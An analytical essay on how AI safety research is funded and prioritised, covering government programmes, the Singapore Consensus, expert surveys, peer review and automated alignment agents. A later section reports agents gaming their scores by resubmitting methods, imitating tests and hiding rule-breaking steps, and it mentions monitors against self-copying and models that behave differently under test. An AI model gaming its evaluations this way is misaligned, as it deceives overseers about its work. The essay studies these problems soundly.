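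In July 2025 the second Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which is mostly about building AI faster and exporting it. Under the plan, DARPA is also to lead a research programme on interpretability (working out why a system gives the answers it does), on controlling AI systems and on making them robust to attack. The NSF and the government's AI testing centre are to help, and several agencies are to organise a hackathon in which researchers look for flaws in AI systems. The stated reason for this research is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

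The 2023 and 2025 documents therefore both offered support for interpretability research, though for different reasons. They did not both support fairness research, because the Action Plan also directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove diversity and misinformation from its guidance on AI risks. The White House had already asked the public in April 2025 for ideas for a new research plan, and the Action Plan called for that plan to prioritize interpretability, control and robustness.

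### A rule against relabelling

In 2023 the NSF opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The agency planned to spend about $20 million, and the first awards, made late that year, came to $10.9 million. Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2017 that small private grants might influence what research the NSF asked for, and by 2023 it was helping to pay for an NSF programme.

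The call for proposals excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. For example, a project to raise the share of pedestrians a car recognises from 98% to 99% would be out of scope as ordinary work on accuracy, even though it would halve the number the car misses. A method that warns the car when the road looks unlike anything in its training data could qualify.

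This rule is easier to apply than the Future of Life Institute's ban on "fishing for money", because reviewers can look at what a project would measure instead of guessing the applicant's motives. Its drawback is that the more accurate car might save more lives than the one with the warning. The rule makes sense if companies will pay for accuracy anyway, which in this example they probably would.

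### The British institute and its Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI systems, does its own research and funds other people's. Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, began on 30 July 2025 with an offer of over £15 million, announced in the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). *The Alignment Project*, also from the institute, lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the initial partners. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing power. The partners also offered venture capital for companies selling alignment methods, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

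By the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and total funding had passed £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported more than 60 projects in the first round. The average grant is therefore about £450,000, roughly three times the average in the 2015 competition without adjusting for inflation.

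The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* is a narrow call for research on how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. For example, a monitor that blocks an AI agent from copying its own files to another computer would address the first problem, and a method for training the agent not to try would address the second. If the training method worked perfectly, nobody would need the monitor, but the institute funds both because nobody can yet show that any training method works perfectly.

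AI companies supply part of the project's money and computing power. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, sits on the project's advisory board with Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The institute also tests these companies' models, and it may find it more awkward to criticise them when it needs their help to run its main grant programme.

The UK AI Security Institute also has a programme for research on society's defences, though the Alignment Project is almost seven times as large. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, explains that the projects study what happens when organisations build AI into systems such as healthcare and energy grids.

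### Did the research change with the names?

Britain's institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When the government changed the name, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

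The British institute's research seems to have changed little when it dropped "safety" from its name. It went ahead with the resilience grants that the government had announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It started the Alignment Project five months after the name change, and its research agenda of May 2025 still included AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour. Its work on bias is the clear exception. The institute might also have done more on other subjects under its old name and instructions, but there is no way to check.

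The American change went further. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that new instructions for the institute's outside research partners no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the expected skills, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. CAISI still tests AI systems for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. It also does work that serves American competitiveness, such as evaluating the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. In 2026 it started an initiative on standards for AI agents.

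Researchers had argued for years about whether to start with present harms or extreme risks. Both governments focused their institutes on threats to national security, which include some of each. The British institute's work covers fraud and engineered pandemics, but not bias in hiring software.

### One document for evidence and another for priorities

After the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the British government asked Bengio to lead an international assessment of what scientists know about advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites their participation as a sign that very different states can work together on the science. Full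 editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report describes evidence and doesn't recommend policies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses that evidence to propose research. It quotes the report's finding that some experts consider losing control of AI within several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. The Consensus then calls for better ways to estimate the risk, for example by calculating how likely each promising method of controlling AI is to work.

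The split also makes both documents easier to agree on. A government can endorse a description of the evidence without accepting a list of things to pay for, and scientists can propose research without waiting for 30 governments to approve the wording. The disadvantage is that disagreements described in the report tend to be missing from the Consensus. The report can describe three opinions on losing control of AI, whereas the Consensus collects points on which most participants agree, and people who hold any of the three opinions can support more research on measuring the risk.

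### From the 2025 edition to the 2026 edition

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2025) came out of a one-day meeting on 26 April 2025 and appeared online on 8 May. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in July 2026, after a second meeting in May.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
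| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Participants | Over 100, from 11 countries | Over 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 experts | The same 8 and 6 others |
| Main areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three and societal resilience |
| Societal resilience | One paragraph | One of four chapters |
| Models anyone can download | Part of a passage on robustness | A separate section |
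| AI agents | Scattered passages | Three sections and a companion report |
| Theory of corrigibility | A named topic | No section or named topic |

The committee prepared the first edition much as it did the second, starting from the International AI Safety Report and existing lists of priorities. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British institute had written some of those lists, and their staff also attended the meeting, so it is not surprising that the result fitted their existing work. Agreement among the participants is therefore weaker evidence than matching lists written independently by 100 people would be.

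The 2026 edition made societal resilience a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Participants in one competition found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Even if safeguards stop 99% of a million attempts at fraud, 10,000 still get through. The new chapter therefore recommends research on repairing software flaws faster, reporting incidents and helping institutions recover. It also recommends measures outside AI, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder to buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus.

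Resilience grew from one paragraph in the 2025 edition to a chapter in the 2026 edition, partly because much of the material on tracing AI-generated images, tracking computer chips and identifying AI agents online moved there. The 2025 edition had already covered these topics in several pages under the heading of control. Newer topics include how outsiders can find out what AI companies do with their most capable systems before release, and how to design institutions so that people don't gradually lose influence to AI. The second topic is hard to separate from AI policy research, which the Consensus still claims to exclude.

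Misuse gets more attention throughout the 2026 edition, which cites a rise of over 26,000% in realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is so large partly because the Internet Watch Foundation, which counted the videos, found only 13 in 2024, but the 3,440 it found in 2025 is an alarming number in itself. Several AI companies had also reported that they could no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping people make biological weapons.

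Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make misuse harder to prevent. A company can put a filter between its model and the public, but anyone who downloads a model can remove the filter. The 2026 edition puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon be available without any safeguards. Its most promising remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In one study, removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as adding safeguards after the main training did.

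This is also one of the few topics on which progress between the two editions can be roughly measured. In 2025 the Consensus reported that dozens of steps of further training were often enough to undo protections against tampering. In 2026 it put the figure at several hundred steps for the best methods of making a model "unlearn" something. The increase is encouraging, although the numbers may come from different tests and several hundred steps is still little protection against someone with a few good chips.

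The third new emphasis is AI agents, which can act on the web or control a computer with little supervision. Companies want to use agents but worry about their reliability, so they are willing to pay for this research. The companion report, which draws on advice from companies that build agents, sets out ten principles for managing their risks. These include giving an agent no more access than its task requires, recording what it does and making sure that people can interrupt it. Working tools already exist for applying some of the principles, but research on groups of interacting agents is less advanced.

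The 2025 edition had a passage on corrigibility and the theory of how idealised agents would reason, both of which MIRI had worked on since 2014. The 2026 edition omits it without explanation. Its principle of interruptibility covers whether an operator can stop an agent today, but not whether a far more capable system would have a reason to resist. MIRI's chief executive contributed to the first edition but is not listed as a contributor to the second. The two changes may be unrelated, but a document that records what its participants agree on can change because different people took part.

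The 2026 edition adds a warning about "safetywashing", in which people use safety to justify work that doesn't improve it on balance. It applies this warning to one of its own priorities, research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Success might encourage companies to build systems that nobody could otherwise have supervised. The contributors still recommend the research but don't explain how a funder could tell useful proposals from safetywashing.

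### Do rivals share an interest in safety research?

Both editions argue that competing companies and countries should cooperate on parts of safety research, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share information about accidents. The 2026 edition adds that the parties would lose little or no competitive advantage by sharing much of this work.

Some of its examples are convincing. Filters that remove child abuse images and instructions for biological weapons from training data are easy to share, and no developer gains from having such material. Companies also have reason to share reports of serious accidents, since an accident at one can frighten the customers of all of them.

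The Consensus cites Bucknall and colleagues for the general claim, but their conclusions are more limited. They considered four risks of cooperation. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in software that both sides use. They then assessed four kinds of work against these risks. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, seemed relatively safe because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Methods for verifying claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, also seemed relatively safe. Shared computers and software were more difficult, as were evaluations of what AI systems can do.

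The Consensus nevertheless lists "risk evaluations" among the promising areas and cites the same paper. Testing whether an AI system could attack a power grid requires detailed knowledge of the grid, which a country will not want to give its rival. The 2025 edition acknowledges part of this problem when it notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. Bucknall and colleagues also didn't study the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their paper can support the claim that some cooperation is fairly safe, but not that rivals would gain from it.

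Someone has to pay for a safety method even when both sides would benefit from it. If a method cost $10 million to develop and were worth $8 million to each of two rivals, neither would pay for it alone, but each would gain $3 million by splitting the cost. If the method also helped the weaker rival catch up, and the leader counted this as a $4 million loss, the leader would lose $1 million by cooperating and should refuse, even though both sides would want the method as much as before. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had a side effect of this kind.

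Rivals have shared safety technology before, which is somewhat encouraging. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without permission. The United States benefited from fewer Soviet accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI filters are similar to these devices, but much of the other research on the Consensus's list is far more closely tied to how the best systems work.

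American and Chinese scientists cooperate on AI safety much more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans did most of their safety research without foreign co-authors. The two countries' leaders did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

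Contributors to the Consensus in 2025 included Chinese universities and state laboratories but none of China's biggest technology companies. In 2026, people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group contributed alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. No US federal agency is listed as a contributor in either year. All the contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers, and going to a meeting takes little effort from a company. Exchanging filters or accident reports would be better evidence that these companies share an interest.

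### No ranking, budget or obligation

*Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends the 2025 Consensus to governments as a "globally aligned research roadmap". The main report of 2026 has 21 sections on different kinds of research but, unlike a typical roadmap, doesn't rank them. According to the report, "not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize" them. A government with £27 million, the size of the Alignment Project, could follow the document by giving each section about £1.3 million or by spending everything on one.

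The 2026 edition gives a partial ranking by describing three groups of problems as critical: misuse, open-weight models, and AI systems that resist oversight or behave differently when they notice a test. It also warns that better tests of dangerous abilities may be critical within months. But the three groups cover much of the list, and the document doesn't compare them with one another or name anything that could wait. Surveys in which experts rank research directions are attempts to fill this gap.

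The organisers, like those of the 2015 open letter, preferred a broad list to a ranking, which would have been harder to agree on. By 2026, however, few AI researchers still needed convincing that safety was a respectable subject, so another broad list was less useful than the first.

The Consensus also doesn't estimate what any of the research would cost, though it calls for faster public and private investment. The costs differ enormously. A few researchers could draft a common definition of an AI incident in months, whereas experiments on training data require someone to train a model from scratch repeatedly. Without at least a rough estimate, a funder can't tell whether £1 million is more than enough for a project or too little to be useful.

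Finally, the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* doesn't require anyone to act. It assigns no item to an agency, company or country and sets no deadlines. The American executive order of 2019 was vague about safety, but it gave agencies an instruction they had to follow. The Consensus describes its 2025 edition as a "living document", and the organisers did update it. The 2026 edition reviews a year of new abilities and incidents, but it doesn't report how much money went to the 2025 priorities or which of the earlier questions researchers had answered.

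## Whether experts or AI systems can pick the right research (2025–2026)

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 listed research without ranking it. The same month, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey that tried to rank research areas. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Only 53 did, about one in ten, and they made 546 assessments of areas they knew about.

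For each area, respondents said how far they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that about $10 million of additional, targeted money over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

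promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. These five areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
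| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas were about better tests of dangerous abilities, while traditional machine learning theory came near the bottom. Open Philanthropy also favored experiments over theory in its 2025 call for proposals.

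Respondents thought some other areas were important but doubted that $10 million would get far:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling who can access a model, and how | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
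| Protecting a model's files and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models on hardware that keeps data sealed off | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting tampered models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 | 3.22 |

Most of these are security problems. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for them. That is a sensible guess, but the survey didn't ask whether $50 million or $500 million would be enough, so a funder with that much money learns only that a small grant probably won't be enough.

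### How fragile the ranking is

Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have ranked third. A 3 would have lowered its average importance to 4.33 and its promise score to about 18.4, putting it sixth. Across the whole survey, areas received about five ratings on average, but the ratings were unevenly spread, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because too few people had rated them. The results for monitoring agents, which had nine ratings, and for uncovering hidden abilities, which ranked sixth with 16, deserve more trust than the result for the top-ranked area.

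Different people also rated different areas. If the specialists on one topic are generous and those on another are strict, the first topic will score higher even when both groups consider their topics equally valuable. The survey results can't separate differences in strictness from differences in perceived value, because the same people didn't rate every area. That would have been hard to arrange with 105 areas, many of them highly technical.

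The rating scale also hides large differences in importance. Two people rating different problems can both strongly agree that solving theirs would reduce the risk significantly, even if one solution would prevent ten times as many deaths as the other. Multiplying the answers doesn't recover that difference, so a promise score of 20 doesn't mean twice as much good per dollar as a score of 10. The cut-off for the list of most promising areas was supposed to be an average of 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 areas listed fall short on tractability. One of those two, understanding how language models reason, is also on the list of areas for which $10 million is too little.

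The survey left out neglectedness, the third factor that many funders use. The question on tractability could in principle have captured it, since the effect of another $10 million depends partly on how much others already spend. But respondents would have needed to know those sums, and the survey gave them only a short description of each area. AI companies and government institutes were already testing models for dangerous abilities, but O'Brien and colleagues still consider this work underfunded. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured it named a lack of money for talented staff as the main obstacle.

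O'Brien and colleagues first invited researchers whose papers they had picked as examples of each area. These people knew the subject, but they also had a reason to say that $10 million for it would be well spent. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues read this as widespread optimism, but one would also expect it from people rating their own work. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether respondents were rating their own areas. Not all the ratings were high, however. The nine people who rated the step-by-step training of stronger systems gave it an average of only 3.22 for tractability.

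The preference for tests over theory is more believable than the order of the top five, because it is based on many more answers. But the definition favours tests, since a theory that takes ten years to produce results can't do well on a question about measurable progress within two.

### How far reviewers agree

A bigger survey would fix some of these problems, but only if experts broadly agree about which research is good. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the National Science Foundation, which had funded half of them. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by coin toss.

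Elizabeth Pier and colleagues got a worse result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. However, all 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good applications with each other.

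In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them. Each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted, compared with roughly three quarters if both had chosen at random. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got much the same result. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with how often the papers were cited. They found no relation between the two among accepted papers, and concluded in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

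*Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha's study of more than 130,000 National Institutes of Health grants, is more encouraging. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after accounting for the applicants' earlier record. But Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data and found that the scores predicted little among the best-scoring fifth of applications, where most funding decisions fall. Citations also measure attention from other scientists rather than whether the research prevents harm.

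In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how much AI safety researchers agree about research proposals. They had an AI system write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers, in two pairs, scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with their partner. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

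After discussion, researchers who were strongly confident agreed with the other pair 68% of the time, up from 59%. But they were strongly confident in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, and agreement across all comparisons was 49%, slightly lower than before. Discussion seems to have made researchers better at knowing when they were right, or at least when others would agree with them. The result counts against panel meetings, where members may persuade one another of something that another panel would reject.

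Some of the disagreement was avoidable. Using transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of it to someone misreading the proposal, 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work and 6% to confusing text. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. More careful reading won't remove these last two kinds of disagreement. The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, because the same AI system wrote all of them and Baig and colleagues had already discarded the weaker ones.

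Averaging more opinions makes a score more dependable, provided that the opinions contain some shared signal. The standard formula is:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters, r is the correlation between two raters, and reliability is the share of the variation in average scores that isn't due to who happened to answer. If r were 0.3, reliability would be 0.56 with three raters, 0.79 with nine and 0.87 with 16. Almost half of the variation among areas with three ratings would then be noise. If r is near zero, as Pier and colleagues found, no practical number of raters is enough. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, such as favoring their own field.

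This suggests that experts can screen out bad research but have little ability to rank the rest. A funder could reasonably use the survey to avoid the lowest-ranked areas, but not to justify giving the second-ranked area more money than the eighth.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

If experts can't rank good projects, perhaps nobody should try to rank them centrally. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case against central direction in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a group of people solving a very large jigsaw puzzle. Giving each helper a share of the pieces to work on alone would be useless, since few pieces in any share would fit together. If a leader directed every move, the group could do no more than one person could think of. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another and each watches for the next piece they can place after someone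 else's move.

Polanyi thought that scientists choose their next problem in light of what others have published, using knowledge of their own skills and equipment that no planner has. He still wanted their colleagues to decide who deserved posts and money, with each judging work close to their own. He also doubted that anyone could foresee what research would be good for. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme about practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

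The 2025 survey illustrates how hard it is to plan research. O'Brien and colleagues settled their list of areas in late 2024, and respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from it. By the time the results came out, new "reasoning" models had raised problems the survey didn't cover.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the main reply in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963). He argued that scientists in a field can judge whether it is ready for progress and whether its people are competent, but are poor judges of whether it deserves money more than another field does. That choice depends on what the work is worth to technology, to other sciences and to society. A specialist on the inner workings of AI models may well spot the best proposal on that subject, but this doesn't qualify them to say whether the next £1 million should go there or to protecting data centres from spies.

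Polanyi's helpers also share the goal of finishing the puzzle. Researchers who follow their curiosity may advance knowledge quickly and still neglect a dangerous problem because it is dull or hard to publish. Polanyi accepted that no one would steer science, but a funder who wants fewer accidents can't accept that. His argument is strongest against a detailed plan that prescribes experiments, and much weaker against a funder that sets aside money for computer security and lets researchers propose the projects.

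### AI agents with a score to improve

Since 2026, some of these researchers have been AI systems. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes nine AI agents that spent a total of 800 hours studying how to train a strong model with imperfect labels from a weaker one. They closed 97% of the gap between the usual result of such training and the result of training on correct labels, at a cost of about $18,000.

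Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then had AI agents try to reduce ten common failures of AI models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, inventing facts, and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and shared the score with the other agents. The agents worked much like the people in Polanyi's puzzle, who can see one another's progress, but Chen and colleagues had chosen which failures to work on.

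The score came from three to five public tests of each failure. For each test, it measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 70% after it, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which lowers a method's score sharply if it does poorly on any one of them. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

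The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for cheating on the goal a user had set) of the gap. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These models were still tiny by current standards, but in an early trial, an agent used about 2,400 examples to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored close to the released model on the same ten failures.

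Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of the failures. The agents overtook the best human ideas after an average of six hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

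The contest was uneven because the people submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents tried more than 160 methods against deception alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result mainly as a reason to have people choose or build the tests and agents search for methods. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150.

Agents trying to raise a score sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Researchers at Arcadia Impact describe similar problems in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, which often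 misled people who looked through them. The agents also tended to improve their assigned metric while missing the point of the task.

### AI systems as judges of proposals

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark to test whether AI models can choose between research proposals. They kept the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about after discussion. Other researchers' scores matched the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched those answers 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

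On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tries out of 20, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The real uncertainty is greater because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. Fable 5's score rose with longer reasoning, from 48% at a low setting to 60% at the highest.

The models failed partly because they focused on how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Baig and colleagues had told both people and models not to do this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, according to their post on *TASTE*. That implies it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. Models did better on those 18 when they couldn't see the question. The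 order of the proposals also affected many models' choices.

Readers of the post objected that the comparison favoured people, who had talked to a partner before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone. One author conceded that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither side had had enough time to form a considered opinion.

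I would add a more basic reservation, if the benchmark were meant to measure good judgement rather than agreement.

Nobody has carried out the 50 proposals, so nobody knows which would reduce any risk. The ten researchers came from two closely connected organisations and may share blind spots, so a model that disagreed with them could occasionally be right.

### Why doing research and choosing it can come apart

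Other benchmarks from late 2026 show a similar gap between solving a given problem and picking one. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI research and measured how well they designed experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert with less than half the computing power. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

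In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with the research published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that research but fell far short on concrete approaches. However, the benchmark rewards models for predicting what researchers will do, and researchers may all be following a fashion.

One reason for the gap is that an agent needs less judgement when it can score each method it tries. If each method has an independent 2% chance of being excellent, the chance that at least one of 160 is excellent is 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰, or 96%. The agent can succeed even with poor judgement, because the scores show which method is best. A funder choosing a five-year programme can't try 160 of them, and may never learn what the alternatives would have achieved.

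Developers can also train models on problems with a score, because they can reward the attempts that score well. To train models to choose problems, they have mainly human opinions, which are expensive to collect and often contradict each other, as those of the ten safety researchers did. Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much novelty should count relative to tractability, and experiments can't settle them.

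Mistakes in choosing research are also harder to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could, without intending to deceive anyone, convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, because errors in work that people can't easily check would go unnoticed. The next test can show that a training method fails to reduce jailbreaks, but not that researchers should have studied something more dangerous instead.

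The gap may not last. Sherburn estimates that models' skill at designing experiments, measured by the computing power it saves, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and some of that skill may carry over to choosing problems. Agents that cost $4 an hour could also make the choice matter less, because a funder can afford to try many ideas that a panel would have argued over. That works only where a trustworthy test already exists. There are several for flattery or jailbreaks but none for the gradual loss of human influence over institutions, so a funder who followed the agents' successes would keep funding the problems that are easiest to score.

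## Counting papers, people and money (2019–2026)

A funder needs to know how much work a problem already gets to judge whether it is neglected. Several groups have counted the papers, money and people in AI safety research, and their totals often differ widely. One group puts safety at 2% of AI research and another at 8.3%. One lists about $550 million from private funders in 2025 alone, while another traces only $764 million in grants over the field's whole history. Most of these differences come from decisions about what to count.

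### A classifier for a broad definition

Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology marked which articles in a sample fitted the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) broad definition of safety research, and refined the definition over several rounds. ETO then collected simple rules for guessing whether an article is about safety, mostly from its keywords, and kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they picked out. ETO used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the rough labels, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

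The 74% is a minimum for each rule, not the accuracy of the final count. A classifier that learns from many imperfect rules can do better than any one of them. A bigger worry is that ETO's examples of useful clues include the year of publication. If the classifier learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, it may accept a borderline article from 2023 and reject a similar one from 2017, which would exaggerate the field's growth.

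ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers published about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The annual number more than quadrupled over the period. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated a total of about 45,000 for 2018–2023, which was still about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too. Both percentages are six-year averages, so the share could have risen within either period.

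### Why the American share fell

ETO's figures seem to show the American share of safety research halving in two years:

| Years covered | Safety articles | With US authors | With Chinese authors | US share of the most-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% (about 12,000) | 12% | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% (about 13,500) | 12% | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% (11,829) | 12% | 30% |

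The last total is a calculation from ETO's newest data, in which 11,829 articles make up 21%.

The underlying data must have changed between editions, so these rows can't all describe the same body of research. From the second row to the third, the six-year window dropped 2018 and added 2024, and the American total fell from about 13,500 to 11,829. With unchanged data, that fall would mean Americans published far less in 2024 than in 2018, but ETO also reports that their output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

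Missing information about where authors work is a likely reason. ETO warns that some articles lack it. Counting those articles in the total lowers every country's share. Suppose 40 of 100 articles have American authors. If the database then loses the authors' addresses for half of all articles, the measured American share drops to about 20%.

This appears to be a large problem in the newest data. The ten leading countries have at most 31,796 articles between them, since that total counts an article by a German and a Canadian twice. At least 24,000 articles therefore have no known author from these countries. Japan is tenth with 931 articles, so it would take about 26 more countries with as many articles as Japan to account for the rest.

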